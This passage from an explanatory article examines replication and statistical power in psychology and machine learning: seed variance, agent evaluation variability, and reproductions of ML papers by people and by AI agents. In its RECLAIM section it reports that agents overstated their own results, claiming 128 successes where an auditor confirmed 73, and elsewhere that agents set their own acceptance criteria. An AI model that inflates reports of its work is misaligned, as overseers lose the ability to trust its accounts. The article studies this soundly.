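The paper credited the high rate to rigorous practices, including preregistration, which means publicly recording hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data. Critics objected that the researchers had not preregistered this central claim, as Spiegeloog's *Wishful Thinking and the Current State of Credibility in Psychology* described in March 2024. The project had begun as a test of whether effects shrink each time researchers repeat a study, and its replication rate became the main result later.

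*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The editors said the researchers had not been transparent about the project's original purpose, had wrongly stated that they preregistered all the analyses, and had chosen outcomes and analyses after the data were known. The researchers accepted that the preregistration statement was wrong but disputed most of the other criticisms.

The paper was retracted without any allegation that data had been invented. Large, careful studies may well replicate more often, but the project had no comparison group of findings developed without these practices, so it could not show that the practices caused the high replication rate. The four laboratories also chose which of their own discoveries to submit, and those effects may have been easier to reproduce regardless of the practices used.

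## Repeated training and test runs in machine learning

Machine learning researchers can often repeat an experiment by running a program again, whereas psychologists have to recruit new people each time. Even so, many published comparisons use only a handful of runs, and some use only one, because each run can be expensive.

### What counts as a repeat

Machine learning researchers often report that a new method scores higher than an older one on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Training starts from random values and usually presents the examples in random order, so the same method produces a different model with a different score each time.

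A researcher can repeat training with a new random seed, which changes the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. A new data split changes the examples used for training and testing. The researcher can also repeat the search for hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as how fast the model learns. All of these test the training method. Sampling a new answer to the same question from a trained language model tests only that model.

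Running the same code with the same seed checks the code. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, warn that fixing the seed can make a number reproducible even when the conclusion drawn from it is not. They trained ten image-recognition networks with ten seeds each on six datasets. The ranking of the networks changed greatly between seeds on a dataset of handwritten digits, but was fairly stable on a harder dataset of photographs. A researcher who used one seed for the digits could publish a ranking that anyone could regenerate exactly with that seed but would not get with most others. The networks' scores overlapped about as much when the researchers tuned the hyperparameters for each network as when they gave every network settings designed for one of them.

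### A gap of one point

Suppose a new method beats an old one by 1 point on average, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds. With n runs of each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) points. With one run each, the standard error is 1.41 points, which is larger than the 1-point gap.

The table compares two success criteria: a higher average for the new method, and a lead that is significant at the 5% level.

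| Runs of each method | Higher average, true gap of 1 point | Higher average, no gap | Significant lead, true gap of 1 point | Significant lead, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 50% | 11% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 94% | 50% | 35% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 50% | 81% | 2.5% |

With more runs, a real improvement is more likely to meet each criterion. But if the two methods are equally good, the new one has the higher average half the time, regardless of the number of runs. Suppose a project checks 100 such findings, half of which are real. If it counts a higher average as a successful replication, its expected replication rate is 63% with one run of each method and 72% with five. If it requires statistical significance, the expected rate is 7% with one run, 19% with five and 42% with sixteen.

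The power figures assume that the researcher knows the standard deviation. A researcher who has to estimate it from the same runs has 29% power with five runs of each method and 78% with sixteen, and cannot estimate it at all with one run of each.

For 80% power, the number of runs of each method is about

15.7 × (σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true gap. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs.

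Reporting only the best run is a form of the "any" rule for combining replications, and it makes false successes much more common. If a researcher runs the new method five times and compares its best score with a single run of an equally good baseline, the new method wins 83% of the time. Each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest, and five of them use the new method. On average, the new method appears to be 1.16 points better, which is more than the real gain in the example. If the baseline's published score is an average of many runs, at least one of the five will beat it 97% of the time. Someone who later trains both methods once each will find no gain on average.

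### Seeds in reinforcement learning

Researchers documented these problems early in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The actions a program happens to try first affect what it can learn from later, so scores can differ greatly between runs.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated animal run, using the same settings but different random seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' progress during training. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). When only the seeds differ, a valid test should give a p-value that small only about once in 600 splits, so this single example shows that a false positive can happen but not how often. Henderson and colleagues also pointed to papers that averaged fewer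 than five runs, or reported only the top few of several.

Switching to another implementation of the same algorithm changed the score even more than changing the seed did. Three published implementations, with networks of the same size, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on the running task. Rerunning any one of them with new seeds would not have revealed this variation.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often such errors occur. They too compared an algorithm with itself, using five seeds per group, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and counted how often a test showed a significant difference. With few seeds, a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed scores, gave false positives about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which requires stronger evidence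 when samples are small, stayed closer to the nominal 5%.

Colas and colleagues also compared two versions of an algorithm that differed by 1,382 points in a pilot study with five seeds each. If the true gap were that large, a one-sided test with five seeds would miss it 51% of the time, and one with ten seeds would miss it 19% of the time. When they ran ten seeds, the difference was significant. However, they calculated these miss rates by treating the pilot's estimate as the true gap, a practice that Simonsohn criticised in psychology.

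Small pilots also give unreliable estimates of the standard deviation. Colas and colleagues give an example in which a researcher who underestimates the standard deviation by 40% plans for seven seeds when 17 are needed. They therefore recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot alone, more than most studies in the field ran in total.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined how the number of runs affects results on a benchmark of 26 Atari video games. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran each of five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The median score across games, which was the usual summary, varied so much that they estimated 50 to 100 runs were needed. To test this, they compared one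 algorithm with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100.

Few teams have the computing time for many more runs. Five runs on the full set of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping the usual three to ten runs but reporting confidence intervals. They also recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all the scores, which varies less from one set of runs to another. A better summary can partly replace additional runs, though it cannot correct a biased choice of scores.

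That bias affected two of the published algorithms, CURL and SUNRISE, whose developers had reported maximum scores instead of the scores at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an earlier algorithm by CURL's method, it did far better than CURL's published results. The difference in scoring explained most of the two newer algorithms' apparent gains over the earlier one.

### What a new seed leaves unchanged

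Even many seeds can give a false sense of precision if everything else stays the same. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several sources of variation in five tasks, including image recognition, language and predicting how molecules bind. For each source within training, they ran 200 trainings in which only that source changed. Resampling the data produced the most variance. Changing the starting values, as researchers most often do, usually produced less than half as much. Twenty independent hyperparameter searches with each of three methods produced about as much variance on average as changing the starting values.

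Runs that share a data split and hyperparameters tend to be too high or too low together. If V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the variance of the average of k runs is

V × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

More runs shrink the second term but not the first. If ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs gives only about as much precision as two independent runs. Repeating runs with the same split and settings is like repeating a study in a single laboratory when the effect varies between laboratories by τ.

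Bouthillier and colleagues found a limit of this kind in practice. In the task where new starting values helped most, averaging over many of them was about as precise as averaging two fully independent runs. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search was more precise, matching two to 100 independent runs depending on the task. It took 21 hours for 100 such runs, compared with 1,070 hours when each run had its own hyperparameter search.

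They then simulated comparisons between two methods. One common rule accepts a new method if its lead exceeds a fixed threshold, which they set at about two standard deviations to match typical published improvements. With one run of each method, this rule accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. With 50 runs, it accepted fewer than 5% of the methods that were no better, but missed about 90% of the meaningful improvements. More runs make the average more precise, so a real lead of one standard deviation, which is below the threshold, is less likely to exceed it by chance. More replications can likewise make a majority vote among weak studies less reliable.

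Bouthillier and colleagues instead recommend estimating how often the new method beats the old one in paired runs, and accepting the new method only if that share is convincingly above 50% and plausibly at least 75%. This rule missed about 30% of the improvements, with about 5% false successes. They calculate that 29 paired runs are enough to detect a method that wins 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of each kind of error. The invented method with a 1-point advantage wins 76% of the time, so its advantage is about the smallest they would consider worth detecting.

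### Repeated answers cannot replace questions

People who test a released language model usually cannot retrain it, but they can ask it the same questions again. Suppose a benchmark has n questions drawn from a large pool of similar ones, and the model answers each question k times, with probability pᵢ of answering question i correctly.

Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its variance around pᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaging k answers divides this variance by k. Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all questions, and B the variance of pᵢ from question to question. The benchmark score averages n questions, so its variance is

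(B + W/k) / n.

Asking each question more times reduces W/k but leaves B unchanged, while adding questions reduces both parts. Repeated answers are therefore like extra participants at one site, and B corresponds to τ² for laboratories.

If the average score is p, the variance between questions (B) and the average variance among repeated answers to the same question (W) add up to p(1 − p). With one answer to each of n questions, the variance of the average score is therefore p(1 − p)/n, the usual formula for a percentage. Measuring how much of it comes from each source requires repeated answers to the same questions.

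*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) provides figures for a small coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code to complete a task. The agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 19.5% of the attempts. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved ten, and had mixed results on the other 35. Variation within tasks made up 34% of p(1 − p), so W is 0.053 and B is 0.104. The table uses these values to compare designs.

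| Design | Standard error if the tasks stay the same | Standard error for tasks of this kind in general |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tasks, one attempt each | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 128 tasks, four attempts each | 1.0 point | 3.0 points |
| 128 tasks, unlimited attempts | 0 | 2.8 points |
| 512 tasks, one attempt each | 1.0 point | 1.8 points |

The middle column is the right one for predicting whether a second test on the same tasks would agree with the first. The agent's two sessions, each with four attempts per task, differed by only 1.2 points. Estimating how good the agent is at such tasks calls for the last column, and for that purpose one attempt at each of 512 tasks is far more informative than four attempts at each of 128.

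Repeats are more useful when comparing two models on the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between the models' scores on each question and sampling several answers per question. If the same questions are hard for both models, most of B cancels out of the difference. Random variation in the answers, which repeats can reduce, then makes up more of the remaining error.

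Repeated runs do not increase the number of tasks in a comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one in which a setup led another by an average of 0.054 across five tasks. Its 0.300 lead on one task contributed 0.060 to that average, more than the full 0.054. The developer then ran each setup three times on all five tasks, but averaging the repeats left only five paired differences to test.

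### How much agents vary between runs

Agents can be especially variable because they take many steps, and each step depends on earlier ones. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models, each in two agent programs and at two randomness settings. Every combination attempted the same 500 software problems ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation, which had a median of 1.5 points, is a better measure of variability.

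The variation persisted at temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to remove random choices. Rounding and the way computers group requests can still change a word, and one changed word may alter everything that follows. In one case, two attempts began with the same 93 tokens (words or word fragments). One attempt then searched a single file and went on to fail, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

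Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers follow from the formula for the 1-point gap and apply to differences on those 500 problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on average, also with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. This variation accounts for about half of the variance that a single run would have if the problems changed too. Even with unlimited runs, an estimate of the agent's ability on similar problems would still have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

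Other studies from 2026 also recommend repeated runs, although most of them used only a few:

- *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate business software. On an expense-claim task, one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a second model scored 0.10 in all three runs. A single run could have made the two look identical.
- *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 42% of the agent setups it tested finished their task in some runs but not in others. On individual tasks, the share ranged from 18% to 72%. The paper measures the reliability of one run by how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between setups. If that share is 50%, averaging four runs raises it to 80%.
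- *ORAgentBench* (2026) describes the variation over three runs of one agent as modest. Its largest standard deviation was 6.5 points, however, more than three times the largest that Bjarnason and colleagues found. That figure covers only the easy tasks, and scores based on fewer tasks vary more.

### When training varies more than the test

Testing the same trained model repeatedly does not measure how much the results would vary if the model were trained again. This variation matters when the finding is about a training method.

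In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained existing language models to reason in Greek. For several weeks they compared data sets and training schedules by their effects on a benchmark score. Then they trained one setup three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had measured, and they abandoned five conclusions.

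The standard deviation across the three training runs was 4.4 points. The error usually quoted for a benchmark of that size, which covers only the choice of questions, was ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, well under half the standard deviation across runs. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very imprecise, and the 95% interval for this one is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even its lower end is above 1.7, so the conclusion that training caused more variation than the choice of questions is better supported than the exact figure of 4.4.

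The table applies the formula for 80% power to this study and to the smallest and median standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues found.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs of each method to detect 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points (steadiest coding agent) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 points (median coding agent) | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 4.4 points (training in Greek) | 304 | 76 | 13 |

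Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that 90% power would require about 11 seeds per method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. They lacked the resources for either. The calculation also assumes normally distributed scores, whereas theirs look more like two good runs and one collapse. If a third of all runs collapse, a comparison of two equally good methods with one run each has a 44% chance of including one good run and one collapsed run, which would create a false gap of about 8 points.

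One effect was statistically significant. Adding a second phase of training changed the score by 6.9 points, which was less than the range between seeds, but the comparison used 15 separately trained models and gave p = 0.0008. Some other measures hardly needed repeats. In all three runs, the model reasoned in Greek almost all the time, and the typical length of its reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. The number of repeats a finding needs therefore depends on what the researcher measures, even within one experiment.

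### Requiring every answer to be right

Variation between a model's answers is a fault for someone who relies on it to do a simple job every time, though averaging treats it as noise. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. Eighteen models answered each question six times.

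The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times, which requires 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. It applies the "all" rule to answers and, like that rule, magnifies small differences. One model was behind the leader by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

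| Model | Single try | Same question right four times | Whole family right four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

Repeating the same question lowered the average of these five models by only 1.3 points. Requiring a model to pass all four versions lowered it by almost another 10. Most of the drop follows arithmetically from requiring all four passes. If a model passes each question 95.5% of the time and its failures are unrelated, it passes all four 83% of the time. The original questions and their variants were about equally hard, so the drop is not evidence that rewording confused the models.

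People would also look less reliable under such a strict rule. Four people each tried the original question from every family. Individually they were right 91% of the time, but all four were right on only 63% of the questions. Because these were four different people, the 63% figure does not show how consistent any one of them was. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the models' scores are not ordinary error rates.

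Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. A single try cannot distinguish a question that the model always fails from one that it usually answers correctly.

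## Independent reproductions of machine learning papers

Rerunning a program with new seeds keeps the original researchers' code, including its mistakes. In an independent reproduction, someone else tries to obtain the published result, often by writing new code from the paper's description. This takes far more work than a rerun, so most projects have made only one attempt per paper. AI agents now greatly reduce the work needed for extra attempts.

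### One reproducer and 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports the largest early project, in which one person tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff wrote new code for each paper and excluded any paper whose released code Raff had seen before succeeding. A paper passed if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. The size of an improvement did not have to match closely. For example, a 300-fold speed-up was enough to confirm a claim of a 700-fold speed-up. By this standard, 162 papers (63.5%) passed.

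With 255 papers, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 58% to 69%. The interval accounts only for random variation in which papers Raff tried, but Raff chose them out of personal interest rather than at random. It leaves out variation between reproducers, which cannot be estimated from one reproducer's results, just as τ cannot be estimated from one laboratory's results.

Raff tested whether success became more common with experience and found no significant relationship with the year of the first attempt (p = 0.67). This makes a learning effect less likely, but a different programmer might still have had a consistently higher or lower success rate. The strongest predictor of success was readability, which Raff measured as the number of readings needed to produce a nearly complete implementation. A specialist in another area might have needed fewer readings of some papers and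 more of others.

A failure may only mean that the reproducer has not succeeded yet, so Raff left out papers first attempted in 2018 or later. A follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, models how long a reproduction takes instead of treating reproducibility as a fixed yes-or-no property.

Having the original code does not guarantee a higher reproduction rate. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites a project that tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers from released code and data, and succeeded with two (25%). With so few papers, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 65%, so the project shows little about the field as a whole.

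### When several teams choose the same paper

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is an annual event, first held in 2018, in which volunteers, including students, choose conference papers and report on their attempts to reproduce them. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) describes a graduate course at the University of Amsterdam built around such projects.

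The NeurIPS 2019 Reproducibility Challenge did not produce a replication rate. Participants claimed 173 papers from the conference, but the organisers wrote in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) that most studies' findings did not suit a single "reproducibility score". The published reports are also a selected sample, because they had to pass review.

Sometimes several teams pick the same paper without any plan to compare them. In the 2021 challenge, at least three teams tested a paper about attacks that make a model's decisions less fair:

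- Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, supported three of its five main claims. They could not reproduce the results from the paper alone, and had difficulty even with the code.
- Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), in a report with the same title, confirmed most of the claims and listed errors in the rest.
- Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022) put "[¬Re]" at the start of their title instead of "[Re]", using the logical symbol for "not" to signal a failed replication.

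A project with one attempt per paper would have recorded only one of these reports, whichever it happened to commission. The outcome also depends on the success criterion, since three claims out of five is a majority but falls short of Raff's 75%.

Other teams have agreed with each other. Skylitsis, Feng and colleagues confirmed the main findings of a paper on attacks against fair clustering algorithms, and so did a second report on the same paper. These cases came about by chance and are too few to show how often teams disagree.

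Two teams may also be less independent than they look. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, including two studies of FACTER, a method meant to stop a language model from recommending different films to similar people because of traits such as gender. The two teams share one co-author.

### Many seeds, one mistake

In *Reproducing FACTER*, Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026) wrote their own version and ran each experiment with three seeds. The original paper did not fully specify which films counted as correct recommendations, so the team used each person's next ten reviews. The quality of the recommendations differed from the published results, and the team traced the difference to this gap in the description. Adding more seeds would not have tested this choice, because every run would have used the same definition.

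When replications share a method, they can also make a claim seem more reliable than it is. FACTER records a violation when a recommendation's unfairness score exceeds a threshold, and then raises the threshold. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues confirmed that violations fell by this count, but the improvement was inconsistent when they held the threshold fixed. Any team that copied the moving threshold would probably confirm the published drop.

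Extra seeds can make a wrong conclusion more likely. Suppose again that a new method beats an old one by 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds. A team reimplements both methods, but a coding error lowers the new method's score by 1.5 points. The team will declare a failure if the new method's average is not higher than the old one's.

| Seeds for each method | False failures, correct code | False failures, faulty code |
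|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 64% |
| 5 | 6% | 79% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 92% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 99.4% |

If the code is faulty, running more seeds makes the wrong verdict almost certain and narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer. An error that favors the new method is just as dangerous. If the methods are equally good but test data leaks into the new one's training and adds 1 point to its score, the chance of a statistically significant false success rises from 11% with one seed to 81% with sixteen.

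Separate reimplementations protect against this because different programmers make different mistakes. Let σ_b² be the variance that coding choices add to the measured gap, and σ_s² the variance from seeds when each method has one run. With m reimplementations and n seeds in each, the average gap has variance

σ_b²/m + σ_s²/(mn).

Adding seeds reduces only the second term, just as adding volunteers at a single laboratory does. Suppose σ_b is 1 point, σ_s² is 2 as in the example, and a team can run each method 30 times. One reimplementation with 30 seeds has a standard error of 1.03 points, while five reimplementations with six seeds each have a standard error of 0.52. Coding choices can change results by far more than this assumed 1 point, as they did in the three implementations that Henderson and colleagues compared.

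### Agents as reproducers

Since 2024, researchers have built tests in which AI agents reproduce papers. Most are designed to measure the agents rather than the papers, and they define success in different ways.

*PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 papers from the ICML 2024 conference without the original code. A language model judges each attempt against a tree of requirements developed with the papers' authors. Each requirement at the end of a branch passes or fails, and the score is the weighted average of these results. The best agent in the original test averaged 21%.

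Such a score measures progress and doesn't show how many papers an agent fully reproduced. An agent that meets half of the weighted requirements in every paper averages 50%, and so does one that fully reproduces half of the papers and meets no requirements in the rest. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a cheaper version that assesses the agent's code without running it, which cannot show whether the code would produce the published result.

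In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a target closer to a pass-or-fail judgement. They chose one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, fixed a tolerance in advance, and gave each of four agents one attempt to reproduce each result. A separate language model audited the logs and outputs. The agents' own reports were unreliable. They claimed 128 successes, while the auditor confirmed 73 in total.

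| What the original researchers released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data but no code | 33 | 15% |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money, so these rates are below the best that AI can do. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a relatively small agent trained for replication outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers not used in its training. Salunkhe and colleagues also note that recent models have almost solved an older test, CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun released code that is known to work.

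The replication rate in *RECLAIM* depends heavily on how an analyst combines the four attempts at each paper. Of all the individual attempts, 18% succeeded. If one success per paper is enough, between 28 and 73 of the 100 papers pass, because the best agents in the three groups succeeded on 28 different papers and there were 73 successes in total. If all four agents must succeed, at most ten papers pass, because the weakest agent succeeded only ten times.

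In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. With one run per agent and no human reproduction for comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause was an agent's error, an unlucky seed or different hardware. If all 76 misses were due to bad luck and were counted as successes, the success rate would be 37% instead of 18%. Some of the 73 successes may also have been due to luck.

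Repeating the attempts would have helped and would have been fairly cheap. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, so running one agent ten times on all 100 papers would have cost about $12,000.

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had a coding agent try to replicate four papers, with three independent runs on each. All 12 runs finished, and the agent matched all 158 of the targets it had recorded. However, the agent itself divided each paper into targets and chose the rule for accepting each result. The targets and rules differed between runs, as did how closely the results matched the published numbers, so three passes did not mean that the same claims had met the same standard three times.

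### Three attempts per paper, and some conflicts

The largest collection of repeated attempts comes from a public competition, held from 15 July to 2 August 2026, in which participants used coding agents to test papers from the ICML 2026 conference. The organisers welcomed several independent attempts at the same paper (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, or about three per paper.

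An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers (11%). This share must be higher among papers that more than one team tested, since a paper with only one attempt cannot have conflicting results.

A reply to a forum post by ProCreations, who placed second, reports 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical statement covering values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 itself at 60 network sizes and found that the statement failed. Another participant tested four smaller values at three sizes, treated a miss near the boundary as slow convergence, and received a "verified" verdict.

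Both participants may have calculated correctly. Testing the four smaller values at a thousand sizes would probably have confirmed the statement every time, so a majority vote could have overruled the one attempt that tested the right case. When a single counterexample can refute a claim, the evidence in each attempt matters more than the number of attempts on each side. Refutations need checking too, and Abid reports that reviewers disproved some of them.

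### Whether repeated runs of an agent are independent

Ten runs of one agent show how reliably that agent reproduces a paper. They are weaker evidence about the paper than ten attempts by unrelated teams, because all ten runs use the same model, with the same knowledge and tendencies.

The failures in *RECLAIM* suggest that some agents are prone to particular mistakes. Qwen3.6-27B accounted for 19 of the 31 attempts that failed before producing any number, and MiniMax-M2.7 accounted for 11 of the 24 failures to install the necessary software. However, each agent attempted each paper only once, so the test cannot show how often an agent would repeat the same mistake.

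Using different agents removes only some of the shared errors. For seven of the papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper, which could mislead any agent. Such mismatches are common. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used an AI system to compare papers with their code and found 609 discrepancies in 87 papers, mostly missing code or differences between the description and the program. Replicators can all make the same mistake if they work from a wrong description, and they will all reproduce any fault in the code they run.

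Suppose each attempt to reproduce a sound result has a 20% chance of failing. In one case, attempts fail independently. In the other, 10% of sound papers have an obstacle that makes every attempt fail, and attempts on the remaining sound papers fail independently 11.1% of the time, which keeps the overall failure rate at 20%. The last two columns assume that half of all papers are sound and that attempts on unsound papers always fail.

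| Attempts | Majority wrongly fails, unrelated errors | Majority wrongly fails, shared traps | Chance a paper is sound if all attempts fail, unrelated errors | Chance a paper is sound if all attempts fail, shared traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% | 0.8% | 9% |
| 9 | 2% | 10% | under 0.1% | 9% |

Nine failures practically settle the matter if the errors are unrelated, but if the attempts share pitfalls, nine failures are barely stronger evidence than three, and the majority's error rate never falls below 10%. The correlation between any two attempts in this example is 0.44. By the formula for correlated training runs, even unlimited attempts would estimate a sound paper's failure rate only about as precisely as 2.25 independent ones.

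An analyst who treated nine such runs as independent would be far too confident. The 10% figure is invented, and the true figure for agents is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by running several agents repeatedly on the same papers and checking whether two runs of one agent fail together more often than runs of two different agents.

Some mistakes that replications share are easier to catch by checking the work than by running more replications. In *RECLAIM*, the most common error was implementing the method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers, which happened in 63 of 400 attempts. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part against a published figure before spending computing time on it. Giving some agents only the paper and others only the code can also help, since a disagreement between the two groups may reveal a mismatch between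 the paper and the code that neither group would notice alone.

### What carries over from psychology

Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, compare errors in psychology and machine learning research. They argue that researchers in both fields imply that their claims hold beyond the sample, data set or implementation they studied, but leave sources of variation undisclosed, which makes the claims hard to refute. Psychologists may not report which details of an experiment could have been different, and machine learning researchers may not report how many settings or seeds they tried before the published run.

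The lesson about heterogeneity therefore applies well to machine learning. A reimplementation is like a laboratory, and it takes several to measure how much the result depends on choices the paper left open. Fixing the success criterion before seeing the results is equally useful in both fields, as the agents that chose their own acceptance rules show.

Reproductions in machine learning are only partly comparable to replications in psychology. Psychology laboratories recruit new participants, but machine learning reproducers often reuse the original test data, so a mislabelled benchmark can affect every attempt. However, machine learning researchers can inspect a program, correct a suspected error and run it again to see whether the result changes. Psychologists seldom have such a direct way to find out why two laboratories disagree. When two reimplementations conflict, finding the line of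 code responsible is often more useful than making a third attempt.

No machine learning project has yet compared the replication rate from one independent reproduction per paper with the rate from many reproductions of the same papers. The ICML competition comes closest, but participants chose their own papers, so the papers with many attempts may be easier, better known or more doubtful than the others. Researchers could still use its public logbooks to make a comparison like the one suggested for the Brazilian experiments, limited to papers with at least three attempts.
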